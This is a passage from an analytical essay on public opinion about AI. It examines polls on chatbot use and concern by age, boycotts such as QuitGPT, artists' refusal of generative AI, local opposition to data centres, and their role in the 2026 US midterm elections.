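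The first column of the table is the larger problem for step 1, because nearly half of these answers were already negative before ChatGPT existed. Few people in Switzerland can have seen an AI system choose between CVs by then. As with Gallup's question about hiring, people can evidently dislike AI they have never seen.

Public attitudes also depend on what the AI is for. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes from 2011 to 2025. People tend to be more supportive where AI seems to add to human abilities, such as by helping a doctor with a diagnosis, and more sceptical where it replaces human judgement or threatens people's rights. The Swiss answers fit this pattern well. In 2023, two-thirds of them still favoured combining human and AI, and outright refusals were most common where a mistake could ruin somebody's life.

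Sorting systems by purpose gives different results from sorting them by visibility. An unnoticed spelling corrector would be acceptable, an unnoticed CV ranker would not, and a chatbot could be either, depending on what someone uses it for. On this view, the forecast uses the wrong variable, because people can only object to a system they notice, but whether they then object depends on its purpose.

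### Agents, and an experiment that nobody seems to have run

There is little evidence on how people feel about agents. Biały and colleagues sorted their 251 studies by topic, including 99 on AI in general, 18 on automated decisions, 16 on generative AI and 10 on self-driving cars. They had no category for agents or for AI built into everyday software. Their search ended in March 2025, when few people had used an agent, so the gap is understandable.

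Two lines of the Swiss table give an indirect hint. Support for a human who decides with AI's advice, which is roughly how people use a chatbot, hardly changed. Support for an AI that decides while a human checks, which is closer to how an agent works, fell from 30% to 26%. But the Swiss respondents were thinking of decisions about loans and prisoners, and someone who wouldn't let software release a prisoner might gladly let it book a train. Friedman is confident that most people don't want to supervise a swarm of agents with access to their bank accounts, and he may be right, but he only asserts it.

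The trust experiments suggest that agents could also cause resentment among the people their users deal with. Clients trust a designer less for using AI, even if the work is the same. A landlord who discovers that an agent wrote a prospective tenant's friendly letter might feel something similar, and would hold it against the tenant rather than the AI company.

None of the studies above compares hidden AI that serves a person with hidden AI that judges her, and the forecast still needs that comparison. Schilke and Reimann come closest, though they didn't set out to make it. In one of their experiments a graphic designer used AI to do work for a client, and in another a professor used it to grade students. Trust fell by 20% for the designer and 16% for the professor, so the results give no sign that people mind AI more when it judges them. But the two experiments involved different people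 and different stakes, everyone knew about the AI, and both measured trust in a human who could still be blamed.

Researchers could test this properly with a realistic job application in which software either improves each applicant's CV or scores it, without any mention of AI. They could first ask applicants how they felt about the process, then tell half of each group that AI had done the work and the other half that an ordinary computer program had. They could then offer everyone a way to object that took some effort, such as writing an appeal. Every applicant would have to get the same outcome, because rejection annoys people whether or not AI is involved.

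If the applicants who received scores objected much more than those who received help, and objected to AI more than to the ordinary program, then hidden decision systems would be building up future opposition and hidden conveniences would not. If neither group objected much, step 1 would look much stronger than it does now. The second result is entirely possible, because most objections to automated decisions have come from people who had just heard one described by a pollster and were not waiting to hear about a job.

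## Whether people who object to AI act on it

The bleak forecast assumes that people will keep using products that contain AI (step 3), and that they will then give up nothing by objecting (the first half of step 4). Opinion polls alone can't settle these claims, because they are about what people do.

Chatbot use has kept growing, from 33% to 49% of American adults since 2024, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 24% used one daily in February 2026. Pew used to ask whether people had ever used a chatbot, which would include anyone who had tried one once, but now asks whether they ever use one. The newer wording is probably stricter, so the true rise may be larger. In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

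### Which age groups use AI and which dislike it

The gap between people's attitudes to AI and their use of it looks widest among young adults. The table combines data on use and expectations from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) with the figures on concern from McClain and Park.

| Age | Use chatbots, February 2026 | Use them daily | Expect AI to be bad for society | More concerned than excited, 2021 | More concerned than excited, June 2026 |
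| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 48% | 31% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 39% | 34% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 38% | 41% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 35% | 43% | 59% |

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, and concern about AI has risen most among them, by 24 points since 2021. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who told Gallup they had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

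Sheera (2026) reported Pew's figures for Novara Media under the headline *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals*. The differences between age groups don't fit that headline well. People over 65 use chatbots least and are the most likely to be mainly concerned about AI. People in their thirties and forties are about as likely as under-30s to use chatbots daily, but less likely to expect AI to harm society. Even if use and dislike did rise together across age groups, the young people who use chatbots might not be the ones who dislike AI.

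### How many people do both

In Pew's surveys, 52% of adults are mainly concerned about AI and 49% use chatbots. Those figures add up to 101%, so at least 1% of adults must be in both groups, but the overlap could be as high as 49% if every chatbot user is mainly concerned. The totals therefore can't show hypocrisy. They also come from different surveys, four months apart. Pew drew both samples from the same standing panel, so it could probably work out the overlap among people who answered both.

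The same addition gives a firmer minimum when the figures for use and opinion come from one survey. Quinnipiac University asked about both in one poll, as did YouGov (2026) in a February poll for The Economist.

| Survey, 2026 | Users | Critics | Smallest possible overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | 49% use chatbots | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly | 12% |
| YouGov | 63% have used AI | 58% have little or no trust in it | 21% |
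| Quinnipiac University | Up to 73% have used AI tools | 55% expect more harm than good in their daily lives | 28% |
| Quinnipiac University | Up to 73% have used AI tools | 74% say the government does too little to regulate AI | 47% |

More than a quarter of Americans have apparently used AI and also expect it to do them more harm than good, but that share can include people who tried ChatGPT only once, in 2023. YouGov found that only 23% of Americans use AI regularly, and the percentages alone don't show that any of these regular users distrust it.

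Minimums like these don't show how far above them the true figure lies. Finding that out requires separate results for users and non-users, which Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) gives for about 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29. In this poll, which Nilay Patel cites, 31% said AI made them angry. The figure was 59% among those who never use AI and 18% among daily users. For anxiety, the figures were 60% and 28%.

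Gallup's figures for the size of each group also allow a rough estimate of how often angry young people use AI. Of every 100 young people, 19 never use AI, and about 11 of those are angry. Another 22 use it daily, and about 4 of those are angry. That leaves 16 angry people who use it weekly, monthly or every few months. About two-thirds of angry young people therefore use AI at least sometimes, but only about one in eight uses it every day.

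Among individuals in this age group, then, the heaviest users dislike AI least, which is the opposite of what the headline suggests. Liking AI presumably leads people to use it, and using it may also lead them to like it, but any such effect of use hasn't been strong enough to stop opinion souring. Excitement among daily users fell by 18 points in a year, to 44%, and hopefulness fell by 11 points, to 38%, although their anger and anxiety hardly changed. The group of daily users will have changed somewhat between 2025 and 2026, so it's possible that less enthusiastic people joined it.

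### Why people use something they oppose

Some people who object to AI feel they have to use it anyway. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* describes a 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina who feels she has to learn AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicts with her ethics. Her concern is plausible, because AI use at work is growing quickly. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never use AI professionally fell from 58% in April 2025 to 45% that November, while daily use rose from 15% to 23%. Those figures don't show how many of the new users were reluctant.

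Competition can produce the same pressure without an order from a boss. Suppose two illustrators share a market, and both would prefer that nobody used AI. If one starts using it, she can deliver faster and charge less, and the other loses work unless he follows. Once both use it, clients expect the lower price and neither illustrator has an advantage. Each can sensibly use AI and still vote for a rule against it, because the rule would bind the competitor too. The last row of the table above may include many such people. At least 47% of Americans have used AI and want more regulation, and it isn't hypocritical to do both.

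People can also benefit from a product they think is bad for everyone else. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users think they benefit. Quinnipiac University found that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those with a job worry that their own will become obsolete. A worker can save an hour a day with ChatGPT and still fear for the labour market without contradicting herself.

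People also encounter AI that is on by default. For *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), Change Research asked 1,741 voters to describe in their own words how they use AI. "It's forced upon me," one young man answered, citing Google's search results. A woman aged between 35 and 49 said she used AI only where she couldn't opt out, and had changed her search engine and personal email to avoid it, which took far more effort than deleting a chatbot. The survey doesn't show how many people have gone as far, and the replies it quotes may be the most vivid ones.

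### Use that people hide

None of this covers people who condemn AI in public but rely on it in private. Asking directly is a poor way to find them, because they have a reason to lie.

Surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points, according to *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026). National figures for AI use at work also vary: 32% of employed adults in Quinnipiac's poll, 38% in Pew's and 55% in NORC's. Different wording must explain some of that, since Pew asked only about chatbots. Ling and colleagues suspected that embarrassment explained some of the disagreement in other surveys, so they asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use and then about other students' use, since people are often franker about others than about themselves.

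According to The Hechinger Report, 60% of students said they used AI tools, while 90% said the average student did. How much the gap shows depends on the question's exact wording. If 60% of students use AI, then the average student does, and every student could truthfully say so. Students may also overestimate how many others use AI, as they do with heavy drinking. A few laptops open to ChatGPT on campus can make it seem that everyone relies on it.

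The researchers asked 98 other undergraduates to explain the gap. Many said that admitting to AI use meant admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work, and one suggested that students feared expulsion. In the University of Chicago's account of the study, Kale says that students feel they need AI to keep up, but much of what they hear from classmates and professors is that using it is wrong.

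A list experiment avoids guesses about other people. Researchers give half the participants a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as "I have used AI to cheat." Participants report only how many statements are true of them, so they don't have to admit to any particular one. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share for whom the sensitive statement is true. *AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit*, an article in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, quotes a study of undergraduates that found almost three times as much AI cheating this way as through direct questions. The ratio can't be that high everywhere, because about 39% admit to cheating in other surveys, and three times 39% is 117%. The newsletter infers from the 39% figure that nearly everyone must be cheating.

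Students who hide their use of AI may not oppose it, and many may just fear punishment. Still, disapproval evidently affects what people admit to, perhaps more than it affects what they do. If Americans also under-report chatbot use to Pew, the overlap between users and critics is larger than it looks. If true use were 60%, for example, at least 12% of adults would be both users and mainly concerned. The people who condemn AI most loudly also have the strongest reason to deny using it, so some of the angry people who told Gallup they don't use AI may in fact use it.

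### Painters who gave in and artists who didn't

In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 17 Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025, with a questionnaire and a long interview every year. Eleven were professionals, working in places such as game studios and publishing houses. The painters resisted generative AI at first. Then they took it up for practical reasons, often because their peers were using it, which the researchers call "reluctant adoption". Later they reconsidered both the tools and what it meant to be a painter. Over the five years their feelings went from curiosity to anxiety, and from excitement to fatigue.

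Their worries about copyright, authorship and insecure work grew as AI spread, even as they got used to the tools. This is good evidence for step 3, because people with strong, informed objections adopted AI anyway, but it does little to show that their objections were never sincere. Meng and colleagues cite earlier research in which clients paid less because AI made the work more efficient, especially to freelancers and people starting out. A painter who refused to use AI might therefore have lost her income without changing the trade.

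The group was small. Four painters, three of them professionals, dropped out, and 13 remained. If any of the professionals dropped out because they had given up painting for a living, those who stayed would make adoption look easier than it was.

Refusal was much firmer among the 15 American artists interviewed by Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. All of them identify as queer artists, and many see their art as a way to build community, which they think generative AI damages. Their use of generative AI closely matched their opinions of it. Nine said they disliked or strongly disliked it, of whom seven never used it and two rarely did. Even the two who liked it used it only sometimes or rarely.

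These artists may have held out when the Chinese painters didn't because they had less to lose by refusing. The American group includes people who crochet, embroider, make ceramics or write fan fiction, and a person who crochets loses little by never using an image generator. A concept artist at a game studio who refused might lose their job. But the comparison doesn't test this explanation, because the two groups also differ in country and politics, and Taylor and colleagues recruited through Reddit and Twitter, where committed opponents may have been quicker to volunteer.

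Some artists make sacrifices to oppose AI even when they have no boss to defy. Taylor and colleagues cite fan-fiction writers who took their stories off public sites to stop companies from training models on them, and who presumably lost readers as a result. Others posted sexually explicit stories to spoil the training data.

The artists understood "generative AI" to mean products that respond to typed requests, like Midjourney and ChatGPT, so their answers may not cover AI built into drawing programs.

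### The QuitGPT boycott

In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the American military's classified networks, hours after the government had blacklisted its rival Anthropic for refusing the same deal. A campaign called QuitGPT then spread on social media, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites data from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, went to the top of Apple's American app rankings.

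That percentage is high partly because few people were deleting the app on the Friday. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* notes that 10 million weekly users would be about 1% of ChatGPT's total, and calls the boycott at that stage "a rounding error" for OpenAI.

ChatGPT was also losing market share before anyone organised a boycott. Its share of the American mobile chatbot market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Fortune (2026) reported that over the same period Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Elon Musk's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. If the figures are comparable, their gains account for all of ChatGPT's loss. People were switching chatbots, and few can have done so because they opposed AI.

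The surge in ChatGPT uninstalls had slowed by April 2026 but not ended. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. Part of the increase is because more people had the app by 2026 and could delete it. Some people who deleted it may have reinstalled it or kept using the website.

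Joining QuitGPT took little effort, since deleting an app takes seconds and anyone who moved to Claude still had a chatbot about as good. The boycott punished OpenAI for one decision and rewarded Anthropic for refusing. It was largely symbolic as a protest against AI, though that was hardly its aim. OpenAI noticed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy". In the Change Research survey, taken a few weeks before the boycott, 68% of voters had never heard of Claude, so the publicity must have been valuable to Anthropic.

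To join this kind of boycott, people need to know which product they are using, be able to delete it and have a rival to switch to, so it is hard to boycott a model that a bank uses behind its helpline.

### Non-users, workers and the limits of scorn

About half of American adults still don't use chatbots. In *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) offered them five reasons. Sixty percent said lack of interest was a major one, 54% named privacy and 45% said they didn't trust the answers. Only 14% said fear of others' judgement played any part, which gives little support to the idea that social pressure keeps people away, though such fear is hard to admit. The list didn't include jobs, artists' rights or the environment, so the survey can't show how many non-users refuse on principle (the "AI vegans") and how many just don't care. Forty percent of non-users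 said they were not at all likely to start within a year. That is about a fifth of all adults, and probably includes most of the AI vegans along with many retired people who see no need for a chatbot.

Refusal at work is even harder to count. Quinnipiac University found that 82% of blue-collar workers don't use AI in their jobs, against 49% of white-collar workers, but a roofer who has no use for ChatGPT at work isn't refusing it. Companies that sell workplace AI, or training in it, sometimes publish surveys of employees who ignore or sabotage the tools. These surveys warrant caution because the seller profits if employers believe they have a resistance problem, the respondents often come from opt-in panels, and workers who haven't got round to trying a tool can be counted with those who refuse on principle. A better survey would include only people whose employers provide a tool, and ask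 those who don't use it why.

Hypothetical questions also don't help much to predict what people will do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 80% of Americans said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and set their tasks and schedule. Ride-hailing drivers already get their work from software, and many of them presumably would have said no too. Some software developers, by contrast, wouldn't join METR's experiment because it meant working without AI.

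The technologist Anil Dash agrees with the substance of nearly every common criticism of AI. But in September 2025 he thought critics had been competing to be the most scathing, and that this "has done zero to slow down adoption", even if much of the adoption comes from default bundling (quoted in Willison, 2025). He points out that people also choose to download chatbots, which are at the top of the app stores almost every day. He wants critics to try another tactic.

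The figures since then mostly support him. ChatGPT use among American adults rose from 34% in 2025 to 44% in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. An effect of "zero" is still hard to prove, because nobody knows how fast adoption would have been without the criticism. If criticism has slowed adoption anywhere, it is probably among young people, who hear the most of it. Their use seems to have levelled off. In Gallup's survey, 51% of 14- to 29-year-olds used AI at least weekly, about the same as in 2025, and adults under 30 were the only age group in which Pew found no clear rise in ChatGPT use over the past year. But about 60% of those adults already use ChatGPT, and use would also level off if it had already reached most of the people who want it.

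## Data centres, jobs and elections

The claim in step 4 that objecting to AI changes nothing is hardest to defend for data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies use to train and run their models. People who dislike ChatGPT can delete it, but to stop a data centre next to their farm they have to persuade a council, a regulator or a court, as a great many Americans tried to do in 2026.

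Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their local area, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

Other polls find different levels of opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found only 49% opposed in a survey that also ended in March. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because Gallup's answer options leave almost nobody in the middle. The rise in opposition is clearer. In Annenberg's survey, opposition reached 61% by the summer, and TechRadar (2026) reports that in polling for Heatmap Pro the share of voters who would strongly support a local data centre fell from 13% to 4% in a year. By October, according to ABC News, about two-thirds of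 Americans opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed building them in their own communities.

### Projects stopped, delayed and moved

Figures on the effects of local opposition usually come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. Fortune (2026) reports that this matched the whole of 2025, and that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the quarter. The second-quarter count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that cancellations doubled in the third quarter and halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment,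 though that estimate may use a different method.

These totals need careful reading because they combine blocked projects with delayed ones, and the delayed ones can be the larger part. In Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an earlier summary that covered two years, only $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion was delayed. A few very large proposals can also greatly change the dollar figures. Project Jupiter, the complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building in New Mexico, is priced at $165 billion, more than the whole first-quarter total.

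It's also hard to know why a project was cancelled. Developers drop plans because they can't get power, money or customers, and an angry public meeting may only hasten the decision. In February the council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres, and residents collected enough signatures to put the rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings. It's unclear whether the petition scared the developer off or the deal would have failed anyway, and a count of blocked projects doesn't distinguish between the two.

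Nationally, the building boom continues. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes the cancellations and moratoria as real but only part of what is happening. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (Levy, August 2026) reported that Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to put more than $700 billion into American data centres this year. So far, opposition seems to have affected where, when and on what terms companies build more than how much they build. It may also have slowed total construction, but we can't observe how much companies would have built without it.

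Governments have moved further than companies. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes states and towns that now restrict data centres before any developer has proposed one. Its examples include Cleveland's temporary pause on new standalone data centres and New York's moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. Governor Kathy Hochul's office calls New York's moratorium the first statewide one. Fourteen states were considering moratoria in June, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion*.

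A proposed statewide ban on data centres in Maine has not become law. But Pluribus News cites a poll in which 72% of the state's voters opposed building them, and the incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

A pause is weaker than a ban, since its stated purpose is usually to give officials time to write rules under which building can resume. But a developer who can't start construction in New York this year has had to change plans because of public opposition, so this part of the backlash doesn't meet the definition of performance.

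### What voters did in November

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of places decided directly on data centres. Merchant's figure of 40 local measures out of 41 comes from one count. The pollster Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, tracked 47 measures, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, typically with about 77% of the vote. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Ashville overturned their village's deal with a developer for two data centres and a gas plant. In Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, 83% voted to lock in a ban.

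The wording of the measures made a large difference. The restrictive side averaged 81% where the ballot simply asked whether people wanted data centres, but 51% on the five measures that proposed a general procedure, such as a public vote on any big development, without mentioning data centres. Its only defeat was on one of those five, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. People seem to object to a concrete project such as a data centre, but to care much less about the rules for approving one.

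About 260,000 people voted on these measures, a tiny part of the electorate, and places that already have organised opponents are more likely to hold such votes. But the national exit polls suggest that other places would have voted similarly. Lundry reports that in the CBS News exit poll 76% of voters, including 62% of Republicans, opposed a data centre in their community.

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television adverts that mentioned data centres, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press analysis. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor whom Data Center Watch had checked by the time of the analysis, 32 supported stronger regulation and 12 supported a ban or a moratorium. David Crowley, the Democrat who won in Wisconsin, was presumably one of the 34. He opposed any moratorium at the start of the campaign, but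 his Republican opponent attacked him from the anti-data-centre side, and he supported one by the end.

Georgia's Public Service Commission election may matter more in practice than most of the governors' races. The elected commission oversees what utilities charge for electricity, and data centres had made bills a campaign issue there. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats won a seat that gave them three of the five, and with it control of the commission for the first time since 1996. A commission like this can decide whether households or data-centre operators pay for new power lines, without a new law.

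Promising laws is easier than passing them, and most of these winners haven't taken office yet. Democrats will control both houses of Congress, but President Trump, who is probably the industry's most prominent defender, can veto what they pass.

### How much it counted

Whether data centres affected votes in the congressional races depends on how important the issue was to voters, and published figures for this range from 1% to 57%.

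| What voters said, 2026 | Share | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates' positions on data centres influenced my vote "a lot" or "some" (asked directly) | 57% | Lundry |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor (NBC News exit poll) | 56% | Lundry |
| Data centres influenced my vote (people could first say "not at all") | 33% | Lundry |
| AI data centres were crucial (AP Voter Poll) | About 25% | Lundry |
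| Data centres were the most important issue in my vote | 3% | Lundry |
| AI was what drove my vote (Cygnal) | 1% | Mills |

The first and third rows come from an experiment by a firm called TrueDot.ai, which randomly split a sample of 1,952 registered voters in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them. It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. The figure was 24 points lower in the second group. Many people will give some importance to any issue a pollster names. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but its funding can't explain a gap between two random halves of the same sample.

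In the exit poll, 56% gave that answer about data centres, compared with 90% about government corruption, 89% about the cost of living and 74% about the war in Iran. Data centres were well down the list, and although they were a real concern for many voters, few treated them as the deciding issue.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes the opposite case, although the magazine supports data centres and calls the reaction to them a moral panic. It argues that even 3% is a lot for an issue that hardly existed in 2024, and that anger about electricity prices adds to the larger anger about the cost of living. It also concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their adverts tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its explanation is that nearly every candidate had turned against data centres, so nobody could gain by opposing them. Another possibility is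 that campaigns used the issue more in districts they expected to be difficult. There is little evidence yet for either explanation.

Edwards (2026) reports in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* that a Newsweek analysis found the lawmakers who had most strongly backed faster data centre construction were the most likely to lose their seats. But it was a very bad year for Republicans in general, and if most of those lawmakers were Republicans, they might have lost anyway.

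The contrast with the local measures is easier to explain. Someone choosing a senator has to weigh data centres against grocery prices and a war, which matter more to them. A ballot measure asks about data centres alone, so even an opinion with low salience can win by 50 points if someone has gathered the signatures. Low salience is therefore a weaker argument for the bleak forecast than it first appears, although ballot measures help only people whose complaint can be put to a local vote.

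### What the industry's money bought

The AI industry also tried to influence the elections through super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, was backed by prominent technology investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, opposed the industry's campaign against regulation.

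The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of that for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had written a bill to regulate AI. His defeat in June is the best evidence that the industry can punish an opponent, although Bores thinks the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

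After that, AI super PACs spent more cautiously. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes them changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, lost, as did most of the Republicans they backed (*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined spending of the cryptocurrency and AI groups at $250 million and reports that most of what they spent on races close enough for money to matter went to losing candidates.

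Here too, the national swing against Republicans makes it hard to tell how much AI affected the result. The industry also still has money, since Leading the Future's network held $34 million shortly before the vote. OpenAI's conduct may be a better sign of pressure. Two days after the election, it published a list of new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for "clear rules".

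### Whether data-centre opponents object to AI

In February 2026, the commentator Yglesias argued in *I’m not convinced the “A.I. backlash” is real* that people who oppose data centres are worried about local effects, not the technology. He was sceptical of the many people, including some AI executives, who expected anti-AI politics to become a major force. If he is right, the votes in Ohio reflect local concerns about large buildings, and we should be slow to count them as part of a backlash against AI.

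The reasons people give mostly support him. In April, Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centres use, with water and energy at 18% each, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself. TrueDot's October survey had similar results, with electricity bills first at 23% and "AI harms" at 15%.

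The timing also supports him. While opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys, the share of Americans who said the government does too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. A sudden revulsion against AI should have raised both.

Lundry also cites a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters to support his argument. Voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Opposition would be expected to rise with proximity in this way if the objection is local.

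Two national polls fit his view less well. The October survey for ABC News found that about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the United States, so they can't be objecting only to the effects on their own roads and wells. In June Volcovici and Lange reported for Reuters on a poll of 4,531 Americans in which only one in three approved of the fast pace of construction. Traders Union reports that 64% in that poll opposed rapid construction and 57% opposed a data centre in their own community. The two questions differ, so it may not mean much that the first figure is higher, but if the objection were purely local, opposition to a data centre in people's own community should have been much higher.

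Residents prefer a nuclear plant to a data centre by a wide margin, even though reactors are large, expensive and frightening to many people. This may be partly because a nuclear plant produces electricity, while a data centre consumes it. Gallup's question also named AI, but nobody seems to have asked half a sample about an "AI data center" and the other half about a "data center", so we can only guess how much of the opposition is about AI.

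In longer conversations, people's objections to data centres sound closer to the older distrust of technology companies that Krugman describes than to planning objections or views about language models. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster whom Mills quotes, heard focus groups call data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Some participants suspected that the buildings would be used to spy on people. When told that data centres also run GPS and Netflix, some replied that those already seemed to work fine and asked why more should be built. People with such views may answer "noise" or "water" when a survey asks for a reason.

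Yglesias seems to be right about why most opponents object to a particular building. He would be wrong to conclude that there is no backlash against AI, because the surveys, experiments and boycotts described earlier show plenty of dislike unrelated to any building. The opponents' motive also matters less for step 4 than one might think, since cancelling a data centre has the same effect whether the neighbours hated AI or the noise. Motive matters more for what happens next, because a town that was angry about its wells has no particular reason to go on to demand tests of hiring software.

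### Fear for jobs

Worry about job losses is more likely to be a grievance about AI itself. In the October poll for ABC News, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, including majorities in every age, party and income group. Half of the respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll worried about job losses in their own household. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of workers worried about their own job, but a household can contain several workers, and parents worry about their children.

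Political campaigns also heard worries about jobs. At the panel Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates in Texas and Michigan, described young union members in Michigan who feared for the careers they were just starting. Some were afraid they would spend years training and go into debt for it, only for AI to take the work. Nathaniel Persily hears similar worries from Stanford students, including skilled programmers, whose fears can hardly come from unfamiliarity with the technology.

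Jobs are also a reason some people support data centres. Among the minority who told Gallup they would welcome one locally, 55% mentioned job opportunities. Both groups may be right, because they are talking about different jobs. Building a data centre employs many people in one county for a few years, while the feared losses would be spread across offices everywhere and could last much longer.

Fear for jobs has produced nothing like the data-centre votes, even though about as many people hold it, because a town can't vote down a layoff. Mamo admitted that there isn't yet a "robust policy response" and mentioned training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but said it is hard to tell when automation was the cause. An employer that cuts staff can blame the economy, and one that stops hiring junior people doesn't have to give a reason. The graduates who would have got those jobs never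 learn which company it was, which leaves them in much the same position as applicants rejected by hidden software.

This could change quickly if unemployment rose and people blamed AI for it. Until then, job fears probably add to the general hostility, and may lead some people to vote against data centres because those are what is on the ballot. Persily similarly suspects that broader anxieties about AI influence how people see data centres. In the TrueDot figures, only 15% gave AI's harms as their main worry, which roughly limits how large this effect could be, provided people know their own motives.

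### Why a new interface doesn't help

ChatGPT started the data-centre boom, but the boom no longer depends on chat. Companies need computing power to train and run models, however people use them. An agent usually needs more computing power than a chatbot for the same task. A chatbot can answer a question about flights in one reply, while an agent that books the flight has to call the model at every step. A search engine that writes a summary for every query runs a model for millions of people who have never opened a chatbot.

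Chips and models keep getting more efficient, so each step needs less computing. That would reduce the need for new data centres only if use grew more slowly than efficiency, and companies that plan to spend $700 billion in a year evidently don't expect that. Gallup also concludes that wider use of AI in the United States will require more data centres.

The move beyond chat makes no difference to people who live near a data centre. They can't tell whether it runs chatbots, agents or spam filters, because the hum is the same. According to step 2 of the forecast, companies are moving AI to places where people can't see it, but to do so they are using some of the largest and most conspicuous buildings in rural America. Job fears should also survive the change, and may well increase, since an agent that finishes a task threatens more work than a chatbot that helps with it.

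Unfortunately, opposition to data centres can do little about hidden decisions. Software that ranks a few thousand CVs needs a trivial amount of computing compared with training a large model, and a bank's credit score needs even less. Both can run in data centres that have existed for years, so employers in Ohio would go on screening applicants as before even if the state banned all new ones.

### What could still weaken it

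If Lundry is right that the election was about bills, the obvious remedy is cheaper electricity. A state could make operators pay for their own power lines, and Crowley is considering a similar measure for Wisconsin. But even removing all worry about energy might change few minds. In Gallup's March survey, 73% of people who worried about the cost and supply of energy opposed a local data centre, as did 65% of those who didn't. The gap was much wider for the environment, with 78% of those who worried about it opposed, against 52% of those who didn't. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) likewise finds that many Americans care more about what a data centre might do to life in their community than about power bills.

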